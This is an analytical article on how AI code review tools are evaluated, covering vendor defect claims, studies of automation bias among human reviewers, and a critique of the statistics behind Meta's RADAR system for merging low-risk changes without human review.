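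Descriptions of what CodeRabbit's number counts began to vary the day it was published. The headline of CodeRabbit's press release says "issues", but the opening paragraph says "defects", as does the download page for its *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*. A trade article from the same day, *Analysis Surfaces Rising Wave of Software Defects Traced to AI Coding Tools*, warned of a growing number of issues to fix after developers had checked in their code. TechRadar used "bugs" in its headline, *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*. In January 2026, CodeRabbit also used "bugs" in a sponsored article on Stack Overflow's blog, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which claims that AI created 1.7 times as many bugs as humans.

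Every issue in CodeRabbit's data came from a review, but other writers later described the issues as bugs found after the merge. An article on the software blog tianpan.co refers to 1.7 times more "post-merge bugs". Anhaia, in *AI-Generated Code Has 1.7x More Bugs Than Human Code*, insists that these are production bugs and not problems caught during review.

Part of the confusion may come from another statistic that CodeRabbit and Anhaia quote alongside the 1.7, a 23.5% rise in incidents per change in one year. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* traces this to a separate report by the company Cortex. Incidents happen after release, but the Cortex figure compares one year with the next, and many things besides AI-written code could have changed in that time.

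Estimating bugs after merging from defects before review requires knowing what share of defects review catches in AI-assisted and human changes. Suppose AI-assisted changes start with 170 real defects for every 100 in human changes. If review catches the same share of both, the ratio stays at 1.7. But if reviewers are more suspicious of AI-assisted code and catch 70% of its defects, against 50% in human code, then nearly equal numbers remain after merging, 51 in AI-assisted code and 50 in human code.

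### What independent studies counted

Researchers who don't sell review tools have published less flattering results, but most of them also count comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,335 changes in three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company, including 1,568 that came after Beko adopted a reviewer based on an open-source tool and GPT-4. The study was independent of the tool's vendor, though some of its authors worked for Beko.

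Beko required developers to label each automated comment before merging. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments, or about 1,040, as resolved, which was supposed to mean that they had implemented the suggestion. The researchers found only 157 commits made after reviewers had commented. One commit can address several comments, but the researchers also suspect that some developers marked suggestions as resolved without implementing them. The share marked as resolved ranged from 55% to 90% across the three projects, which all used the same tool.

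The average time from opening a change to closing it rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two of the three projects and fell in the third, from just over six hours to just over three. Human comments per change in the third project also fell, from an average of 0.37 to 0.08, so some of the time saved may have come from people reviewing less. Across all three projects, the number of human comments did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed to any of these differences. Slower closure could be a good sign if developers spent the time fixing real bugs, but the researchers did not count defects.

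Of the 22 developers who gave their opinions, 14 thought the tool had slightly improved code quality. In the larger survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of review and 4% thought it had made it worse. Respondents couldn't take account of defects that everyone had missed. One developer at Beko worried that reviewers would assume the bot had reported every other problem and stop looking.

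Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, checked what the review comments said. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an old model by then, review 179 open-source changes on which people had made 447 valid suggestions. ChatGPT made 10% of the same suggestions, or 23% counting looser matches. It also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had raised. The researchers read 292 of these and judged 115 (about 40%) meaningful, 68 irrelevant to the change and 86 too generic. They didn't know the projects well enough to judge the other 23.

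If the sample is typical, ChatGPT made about 470 meaningful extra comments, slightly more than the 447 suggestions from human reviewers. To find them, developers would have had to read about 720 others. The "meaningful" comments also varied widely in value. One identified a bug that human reviewers had missed, in which code meant to shorten two long lists of domain names overwrote the first list with the second. Another suggested recording more detail about an error to make debugging easier. The 40% is therefore an estimate of the share of extra comments that deserve a developer's attention, and the share that would prevent a defect is probably much lower.

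Estimates of a tool's precision also vary with the method. Signal65's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026), a test by an analyst firm, gave CodeRabbit a precision of 95.88%, which implies about 4% of its reports were wrong. In the data from Lin and colleagues, developers rejected as invalid 35.8% of the comments about functional defects that received a reply. CodeRabbit may have improved since that data ended in September 2025, and developers may reply more often to mistaken comments. Developers also rejected many comments for reasons that a precision test could ignore, for example because a correct suggestion was outside the scope of the change. A team would be unwise to expect either figure in its own code.

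### Ranking the measures by closeness to harm

The measures below run from the furthest from harm to the closest.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | Remarks made by the reviewer | Rises with larger changes and more false alarms |
| Comments accepted | Remarks that authors agreed with or acted on | Includes trivial and mistaken edits |
| Reverts | Merged changes that a team undid | Misses defects fixed in other ways and includes some sound changes |
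| Incidents | Failures serious enough to record | Too rare for small teams to compare, and can have other causes |
| Confirmed escaped defects | Bugs traced to a change that had passed review | Takes work to trace and misses bugs that nobody has found |

Anthropic's 54% and CodeRabbit's 1.7 are based on comments posted. Beko's 73.8% is based on comments accepted, as is Martian's benchmark, which scores review tools by whether developers act on their comments. CodeRabbit, which ranked first, notes that Martian examined its reviews of nearly 300,000 changes. A sample that large makes the acceptance rate very precise, but the rate doesn't measure whether the accepted comments prevented any defects.

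Accepted comments can also cause defects. A reader of the Linux news site LWN made this point in April 2026 about Sashiko, an automated reviewer. If a tool catches half of the bugs in the code but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse. The tool's acceptance rate would still be high, because the developers followed its suggestions.

Incidents are much closer than reverts to what users experience, but they are rare. At one incident per 1,000 changes, a team that merges 2,000 changes has about a 14% chance of seeing none, even if its review hasn't improved. Some incidents also come from failed hardware or unexpected traffic. Results can differ greatly between the two measures. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by Meta's automated system have one third the revert rate of other changes but one fiftieth the incident rate.

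Confirmed escaped defects are a better measure than incidents for judging a reviewer, because a team can match each one to a change that the reviewer passed. They also include quiet faults, such as a wrong total on an invoice, that never become incidents. Incidents could arguably go last in the table, since an incident is itself a harm and many escaped defects do little damage. However, a team can record the severity of each defect so that a spelling mistake doesn't count as much as lost data. None of the figures quoted by Anthropic, Cloudflare or CodeRabbit is a count of confirmed escaped defects.

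### What a revert rate misses and wrongly includes

The revert rate misses many defects because developers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, which engineers call fixing forward. They may do this because other work already depends on the faulty change or because the fix is quick. Coding agents can make fixes quicker, so a team that adopts them may revert less often without producing fewer defects.

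In the hypothetical example below, a team merges 1,000 changes before adopting a coding agent and 1,000 afterwards. The number of defective changes stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes merged | 40 | 40 |
| Defects not yet noticed | 10 | 10 |
| Defects fixed forward | 20 | 25 |
| Defective changes reverted | 10 | 5 |
| Sound changes reverted as a precaution | 8 | 8 |
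| Revert rate | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The revert rate falls by more than a quarter, even though just as many defects get past review. Counting follow-up fixes as well as reverts would avoid this mistake, but follow-up fixes are harder to count, since a later edit to the same code may be a repair or the next planned step. He and colleagues expect more lenient review to increase both reverts and follow-up fixes. They also warn against relying on the share of changes that a team merges, because a more lenient reviewer lets more changes through.

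Defects that nobody has noticed yet are a particular problem when a company compares recent changes with older ones. A change merged last week has had less time to cause trouble than one merged a year ago, so the newer group will tend to have fewer reverts even if it is no safer. A fairer comparison would count only reverts within, say, 60 days of each merge and leave out changes less than 60 days old. This would still miss defects that take longer to notice, but in both groups.

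Precautionary reverts, by contrast, raise the revert rate. During an outage, engineers may undo several recent changes at once to restore the service before they know which one is at fault. The sound changes among them count as reverts, as do changes that a company withdraws for business reasons. A team that undoes three suspect changes within minutes of an outage will therefore have a higher revert rate than one that leaves the service broken for an hour while it writes a fix.

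## What AI review does to human reviewers

Where people still review changes, the number of defects that escape depends partly on how they respond to the automated reviewer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong finding or fail to look for defects the machine didn't report. The second failure matters more for escaped defects, because the reviewer may be the last person to read the code before the merge.

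Kamalı and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how the bias could spread through a chain of tools. An agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue, and the author approves the link without checking it. Later agents then summarise the change in the wrong context and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. The most detailed evidence on real reviewers comes from one small experiment and one company's records.

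### A controlled experiment with 29 developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Twenty-eight were working professionals, and one was a former professional in graduate school. The group's median programming experience was ten years. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

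The researchers used six programs, including a maze generator, a number converter and a noughts-and-crosses game. Each had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. They planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. About 70% were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplication or documentation that didn't match the code. The rest were functional faults, such as the number converter using base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

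In the manual condition, developers had no AI review. In the second condition, they received a review that GPT-4 had written through ChatGPT Plus. In the third, they received a complete and correct list of the planted issues, which simulated a future tool that catches every important problem. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. Software in the code editor recorded what they did, and they rated their confidence in each finished review from 1 to 5.

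| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied, average | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
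| Confidence, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported significantly more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and GPT-4's additional issues averaged 1.6, compared with 1.8 for the additional issues people found unaided and 2.2 for the planted issues. The finding that AI review did not uncover a larger number of serious issues therefore rests on the planted ones, many of which concerned maintainability. The final reviews were also longer, at about 28 sentences against 16.

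The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. The AI reviews clearly didn't save much time, but the experiment was too small to show that they added any. The researchers also discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as errors.

The result for planted issues is just as uncertain. In the paper's statistical model, the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the standard error implies a 95% range from about half the odds to about double. If developers would otherwise find an issue half the time, they could find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time with GPT-4's review. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be too small and call for replications.

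### How far the AI review steered the developers

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average before developers read them. Developers working alone found 50%. If developers given GPT-4's reviews had kept everything it found and caught half of the remaining 58%, their final reviews would have contained 71%. Their actual median was 50%, so they added only about 8 points, or one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. This calculation is rough because it compares an average with a median, but one in seven is lower than the 20% recall assumed for a skimming reviewer in the example at the start.

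Automation bias may not explain the whole shortfall, because the issues that GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average and people would have found fewer of them anyway. The locations of developers' comments are better evidence that GPT-4's review steered them. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, but those that started from GPT-4's review tended to cover the same lines as one another. On the Java number converter, three developers working manually raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three such issues from three developers who had GPT-4's review. A team that assigns two people to a change so that each can catch what the other misses would lose some of that benefit if both start from the same AI review.

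Developers given the complete list seem to have looked for other problems about as hard as those with no list, which is evidence against the stronger claim that people stop searching once they have an AI review. Developers working manually reported 7.7 issues on average, of which about two were planted, while those with the complete list reported 9.6, of which four were planted. That leaves 5.7 other issues for the manual group and 5.6 for the group with the complete list.

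Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and discarded the rest. The paper doesn't report how many of those issues were wrong, so it is unclear whether they discarded the right ones. Developers with the complete list seem to have checked what they read, since they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those writing from scratch.

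Developers' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had missed. Those who were told about every planted issue were barely more confident than those who had found half of them. However, the experiment can't show how people behave when the automated reviewer finds nothing, which is when false confidence is most likely. At least one of the 12 GPT-4 reviews reported no issues, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

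Reviewers' attention can also be steered without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues that changed the order of the files and found that the 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files that came first. In another experiment, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing review comments, and the comments helped them find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. Pointing a reviewer at part of the code can therefore improve a review if the serious defects are in that part or resemble the ones already pointed out.

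### Newer models and later experiments

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is several generations old. In this experiment, it received the code in a single prompt and had no tools to run or search it. The best agents that Yang and colleagues tested are far more capable. A developer who followed such an agent's comments would find more real defects than one who followed GPT-4's. But developers who come to trust a better agent may also search less carefully for defects it missed, and an experiment with an older model can't show which effect is larger.

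Nobody appears to have published a replication with a current model. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill development among people who review AI-written changes. Several other experiments address related questions.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reports two randomised trials at Meta. After a human reviewer commented on a change, GPT-4o suggested a fix for the change's author. In the first trial, in late 2024, reviewers could see these fixes too. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 5.5% or 6.7% more time looking at them (the paper gives both figures). The delay grew with the number of suggestions shown, even when reviewers only viewed them. Meta then collapsed the suggestions on reviewers' screens, and a second trial found no significant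 slowdown. Displaying AI output can evidently take up reviewers' time even when it is meant for someone else. The trials didn't measure whether reviewers found more or fewer defects.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an assistant that summarised each change before the developer began reading with one that responded only when asked. Developers mostly preferred to have the summary first, but the on-demand assistant let them examine the code without unconsciously depending on its initial hints. The experiment collected developers' opinions and did not count the defects they found, so the arrangement they preferred may not have produced better reviews. Tufano and colleagues recommend running the AI review only after the person has finished.

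*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eye movements as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Developers spent more time on the labeled code but scrutinized it no differently. This is mildly reassuring about how people treat AI as an author, but they may treat it differently as a fellow reviewer.

### What 802 developers' records show

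The study by He and colleagues has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the experiment. It covers 196,212 changes by 802 developers in their normal work, from January 2024 to April 2026, but it records only what reviewers did, not why. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

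The share of changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread from about 19% to about 84%. The company's total volume of changes also grew 3.1-fold, so the falling share can hide how much reviewing people did. The table below applies the study's approximate shares to every 100 changes in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 in April 2026.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
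| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the 1.5-fold growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Almost all of the additional changes were therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. Changes with no human review became about nine times as common.

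This pattern could arise without any automation bias. Reviewers who can comment on only a few changes a month will silently approve more of the rest as volume grows, whether or not an AI has reviewed them. Company policy also caused some of the decline, since late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. A better test of bias would compare how often people commented on changes the AI had passed as clean with how often they commented on similar changes it had not reviewed. He and colleagues don't report that comparison.

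Overload and bias can also reinforce each other. He and colleagues cite warnings from older automation research that people gradually come to rely too much on a system when they can't keep up with what they supervise. If that happened here, the AI review may have made silent approval feel safer to a reviewer who was already short of time.

There is some evidence that reviewers still paid attention to AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target of doubling output, changes it had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. They were equally likely to receive a human review. The labelled changes may have been more complicated, which could explain part of the difference in comments and time.

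The company regained its speed by giving fewer changes a full human review. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The threshold for all changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share received no written human comment.

### What a flat revert rate is compatible with

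Over the same period, the company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. If a share *d* of changes is defective, review catches a share *r* of those defects, and the team later notices and reverts a share *q* of the rest, then the revert rate, excluding precautionary reverts, is d(1 − r)q. This rate can stay the same even if *d*, *r* and *q* all change.

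Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are defective, and the team originally missed 50 of them in review and later reverted 20% of those, or ten changes. Each of the outcomes below also produces ten reverts.

| After the switch to AI review | Defects missed in review | Share later noticed and reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Weaker review and weaker detection afterwards | 70 | 14% | 10 |
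| Better review and better detection afterwards | 40 | 25% | 10 |

The change in review could make defects harder to detect later. If nobody has read a piece of code, fewer engineers know it well enough to recognise when it misbehaves or to trace a fault back to it. Newman and colleagues looked for this loss of understanding in their survey, with unclear results. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase, and 38% disagreed. Detection could also improve, for example through better monitoring. Review could even get worse without more defects escaping, if coding agents make fewer mistakes to begin with.

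By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, AI use had increased each developer's bug-fix changes at the company 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The additional fixes could mean that more defects were escaping, or that developers had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

The researchers also checked whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But their chance of opening a new feature rose almost as much, so most of the difference came from developers being busier in general. The estimated gap between the two increases was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. This is modest evidence against a large increase in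 quick repairs, though it leaves out fixes by anyone other than the original author.

The study also found that after the company set its target, changes with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. The study did not measure how often the team undid AI-written changes, so this result does not show that they were undone less often.

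### Whether AI frees reviewers for harder questions

A more favourable explanation for fewer human comments is that reviewers leave style, naming and routine bugs to the AI and focus on whether a change is well designed and whether the team needs it. If so, approving a small, sound change without comment could be a sensible use of a reviewer's time.

The best evidence for this view comes from Newman and colleagues. Among 322 developers who had worked in the field since before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they were putting more effort into checking that changes addressed the right problem, and 15% said they were not. Interviewees who trusted AI to clear up many defects felt more comfortable concentrating on these questions. Of about 1,200 developers who described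 how they responded to AI comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

However, the survey covered changes since AI-assisted coding arrived, so its results don't show that AI review caused the shift. Reviewers may be doing some of the extra high-level work because authors do less of it. In the survey, 44% of respondents said that authors now discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes, according to 49% of respondents, while 26% found this less common. Reviewers may therefore be thinking about what a change is for only because nobody settled that earlier.

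Reviewers' answers about strain also suggest that AI has not freed much of their attention. Among respondents, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, against 19% who said less often; 56% found reviewing more mentally draining than before, and 24% disagreed. AI review may still have helped, since the growing volume of changes could have made matters worse without it. Most respondents thought it had improved their reviews.

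Dividing the work also makes the team depend on the AI to find any defects in what people no longer check. Crupi and colleagues concluded from their comparison with an older ChatGPT model that people would still need to inspect the code. Current agents are much better, but they still miss many bugs. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those who described how they used AI for review used it to understand changes and guide their review, so the steering seen in the small experiment is relevant to everyday work.

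That experiment also partly tests whether AI frees reviewers' attention. Developers who received the complete list no longer had to find the planted issues, but they neither finished sooner nor found more problems of other kinds. However, the programs were at most 528 lines long and had no wider system or customer requirements, so developers had little chance to find the design problems that AI review is supposed to leave them time for.

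## Meta's system for merging changes without human review

Meta no longer has a person review every change before it merges. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves and merges changes it classes as low-risk and sends the rest to human reviewers (Adams et al., May 2026).

Meta built RADAR because developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. In one year, the average number of significant lines of code in a change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

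The extra code did not bring a matching increase in finished features. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reported for Reuters that internal data suggested Meta's agents were failing to deliver the productivity gains the company had hoped for. Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou* gives figures from the same investigation. AI-assisted changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but new or improved features reaching users rose only 36%. Incidents rose 40%, and the time teams spent resolving them rose 70%. Meta did not comment on these figures. They cover the whole company, so they don't show whether RADAR prevented or caused any incidents.

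### A risk score that began by holding changes back

RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta first used for code freezes. During a freeze, a company lets few or no changes through, usually because it expects heavy traffic or has fewer engineers on hand to fix an outage. Meta used to ask experts to name the sensitive parts of the codebase and then held any change that touched them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method would have held 27.3% of past changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model holding the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%.

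When Meta used the model during a winter freeze, the model held back only 16% of changes. Developers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. Other differences between the two winters could account for part of the drop in outages.

Meta later replaced the statistical model with a language model. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained it on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident. The model reads a change's title, test plan and code, and the probability it gives for an incident is the risk score. The researchers tested it on 181,052 changes from one part of the company, 305 of which had caused incidents. The half it scored as riskier contained 88.5% of the incidents. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the company had found 19 uses for the score, and during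 one event in 2024 had used it to let through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped.

During these freezes, changes still normally went through peer review before release, so a risky change that got a low score still had to pass a human reviewer. RADAR uses a low score as a reason to skip human review, which makes a scoring mistake more serious.

A low score may not mean that a change is safe to merge without review, because the 2024 model learned from changes made when peer review was standard. A low score meant that similar changes had rarely caused incidents *after* people had reviewed them. If reviewers routinely corrected some dangerous kind of change, it could look safe in the training data but cause incidents once nobody reviewed it. Mockus and colleagues found that the number of reviewers was among the most important inputs to their earlier model, so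 review carried some information about risk. Meta may since have retrained the model on changes that RADAR merged, which would reduce the problem, but Adams and colleagues do not describe its current training data.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR first sorts changes by whether a person or a program wrote them. Some of the programs are codemods, which make the same kind of edit throughout a codebase. If a codemod follows fixed rules and uses no language model, engineers can approve it once, and its individual changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review. If a codemod uses a language model, its edits can vary, so RADAR checks each change.

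Many of the other machine-written changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine code maintenance. RACER works from what Meta calls runbooks, each a stored prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code or repairing broken tests. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without any human revisions.

A recipe qualifies for RADAR only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no incidents, had low rates of reverts and human rejections, and produced enough merged changes for Meta to judge it. The cut-offs are important, but the paper does not give them. In the test data from Abreu and colleagues, about one change in 600 caused an incident. A recipe with that average rate would have a 60% chance of producing 300 changes without an incident, so that record would be weak evidence that it was safer than average. Meta would need about 1,800 changes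 without an incident to be 95% confident that the recipe was safer.

Meta also keeps a blocklist that permanently bars some recipes that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas, as well as recipes with certain words in their names, such as "test". Each recipe has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, depending on its record. The caps' stated purpose is to stop one recipe from flooding the merge queue, but they also limit the damage from a recipe that goes wrong. At the highest cap, a fault that takes three days to notice could still be in 6,000 changes.

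Whatever the risk score, RADAR does not accept changes to open-source code, to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on companies' financial reporting), or to code that requires additional reviews. It also excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that contain blocklisted phrases or touch blocklisted files. For changes by people, it also checks the author. Software engineers and data scientists qualify, as does anyone with more than ten changes in the past year, but engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible if the change fails.

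A change that passes these exclusions must also have a low enough risk score. Meta sets the threshold by rank, so a threshold of 5% admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores.

| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |
| RACER recipe on the trusted list | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other recipes and AI tools | Safest 20% | Yes |
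| Approved codemod with fixed rules | None | No |

Each part of the company can change these settings. Adams and colleagues mention one organisation whose threshold for machine-written changes is so loose that the risk score effectively no longer screens them, leaving the decision to the AI reviewer. Elsewhere they report that the same organisation applies the 50% threshold to its trusted recipes, so it is unclear how many changes bypass the score.

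The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories. Safe categories include formatting, documentation, removal of unused code, and refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged. Warning signs include a suspected bug, a security weakness or a large structural edit, and any one of them sends the change to a person. To approve a change, the reviewer must place every part of it in a safe category and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. How strict this cut-off is depends on how often changes rated 8 turn out to be defective, which Adams and colleagues do not report.

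Deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, follow the AI review. A machine-written change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. This delay protects Meta only if someone looks at the code in that time. The paper doesn't give the length of the delay or the number of changes that people stopped. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day, people probably looked at no more than a small share of the changes.

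Changes written by people go through two stages. In the first, which Meta calls verification, a change that passes can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. In the second, RADAR cancels that review if the change meets stricter criteria, which the paper does not specify. Authors can always choose to wait for a human reviewer. If any use of RADAR leads to an incident, Meta can pause automation for that use without stopping the whole system.

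### How much of the fifty-fold gap comes from choosing safe changes

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Its changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. Both differences were statistically significant.

However, RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, so its incident rate would be below average even if its AI reviewer approved every change it received. An example that Adams and colleagues use to explain the risk score shows how large this selection effect can be. In it, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of every 100,000 changes would cause an incident, the 90,000 unflagged changes would include 40 of them, and their incident rate would be less than half the average.

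| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 4.4 |

The unflagged changes have an incident rate 13.5 times lower than the flagged ones before any review. This example only illustrates the effect, because it would admit the safest 90% of changes, while RADAR's thresholds admit the safest 5%, 20% or 50%.

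The older test by Abreu and colleagues allows an estimate for the 50% threshold. The riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of incidents and the safer half 11.5%, so the riskier half had 7.7 times the incident rate of the safer half. Stricter thresholds should select even safer changes, though the researchers did not report results for the safest 5% or 20%. The score has probably also improved since then. Flagging 10% of changes caught 42.3% of incidents in 2024 and 60% in the newer example.

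Results from a model at Amazon's Prime Video suggest that selection alone could produce a gap in incident rates even larger than RADAR's. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8% on past data, and proposes using it during live events, when the company blocks all changes even though only about 5% have historically caused incidents. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, such a model would flag about 43, including 39 harmful ones. The other 957 would contain about 11 harmful changes, an incident rate more than 80 times lower than in the flagged group. This estimate assumes that the test data had the same 5% share of harmful changes. The team had not yet tried the model in shadow mode.

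RADAR also selects changes using criteria that the risk score does not capture. It excludes sensitive code, admits only recipes with clean records, and favours kinds of edit that can hardly break anything. Abreu and colleagues point out that a change that only adds comments can never cause an incident. If the risk score accounts for a 7.7-fold gap, the other filters would need to lower the incident rate by a further factor of 6.5 to explain the whole difference. That would happen if about 85% of the changes they let through were edits that could not cause an incident.

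A large part of the fifty-fold gap almost certainly comes from how RADAR's changes were chosen, and better review is unlikely to explain most of it. If RADAR's changes had started out as risky as the others, its reviewer would have had to prevent at least 98% of the incidents they would have caused, and more if human reviewers caught anything in the other group. The best agent in CRBugBench found 72% of known bugs, which would reduce the number that escaped by a factor of 3.6. RADAR's reviewer might stop more than that, because it can reject a change that looks doubtful without identifying the bug.

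The gap can also grow without any change becoming safer. Suppose RADAR handles a random half of the changes in the safer half of the 2024 test data, and people handle everything else. RADAR's incident rate is about 5.5 times lower than that of the other changes. If RADAR also handles the rest of the safer half, the gap grows to 7.7 times, because people are left with only the riskier changes.

The difference between the revert and incident results fits this explanation. Meta trained its risk score to predict incidents, so selecting changes with low scores should exclude incidents more effectively than ordinary defects. RADAR's changes have about 17 times as many reverts per incident as other changes. The revert rate may therefore be the better guide to everyday faults, even though reverts miss many defects. Selection alone could also produce the fall in reverts, to one third, more easily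 than the larger fall in incidents.

### Changes reviewed and changes merged

Another problem with both rates is that Adams and colleagues count reverts and incidents from merged changes but divide by the number of changes that RADAR *reviewed*. RADAR did not merge 203,570 of those 535,290 changes. Their authors may have abandoned some, and others may have merged after a person reviewed them.

If the counts include only the changes that RADAR merged, dividing them by all reviewed changes understates the rates by a factor of 1.6. The incident rate per merged change would then be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes instead of one fiftieth, and the revert rate would be just over half instead of one third. The gap would still be large for incidents but much smaller for reverts.

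If the counts also include changes that RADAR turned down and people later approved, the correction would be smaller or unnecessary, but the results would partly measure human review. The paper does not specify whether the counts include those changes, or whether the rates for other changes are based on merged changes or all submitted ones. It also gives no separate results for codemods with fixed rules, which may have contributed many safe changes that no AI reviewer read.

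### The relaxed threshold and the time saved

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making them less safe, but their figures don't establish either claim. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes in the most recent week, but the paper gives no approval rate from before the switch. It also gives no comparison for the verification pass rate of 26.31%.

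The safety figures are the one third and one fiftieth given earlier, calculated over all 535,290 changes. They combine the periods before and after the switch, so they could hide a sharp deterioration. Suppose other changes cause 170 incidents per 100,000, while RADAR's cause 2 per 100,000 under the strict threshold and 6 under the relaxed one. If 65% of RADAR's changes came before the switch, its overall rate would be 3.4, one fiftieth of 170, even though its incident rate had tripled. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta, but the published totals can't rule it out.

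The paper also reports an "over 330% reduction" in the median time from submitting a change to closing it. A duration cannot fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If Adams and colleagues meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%.

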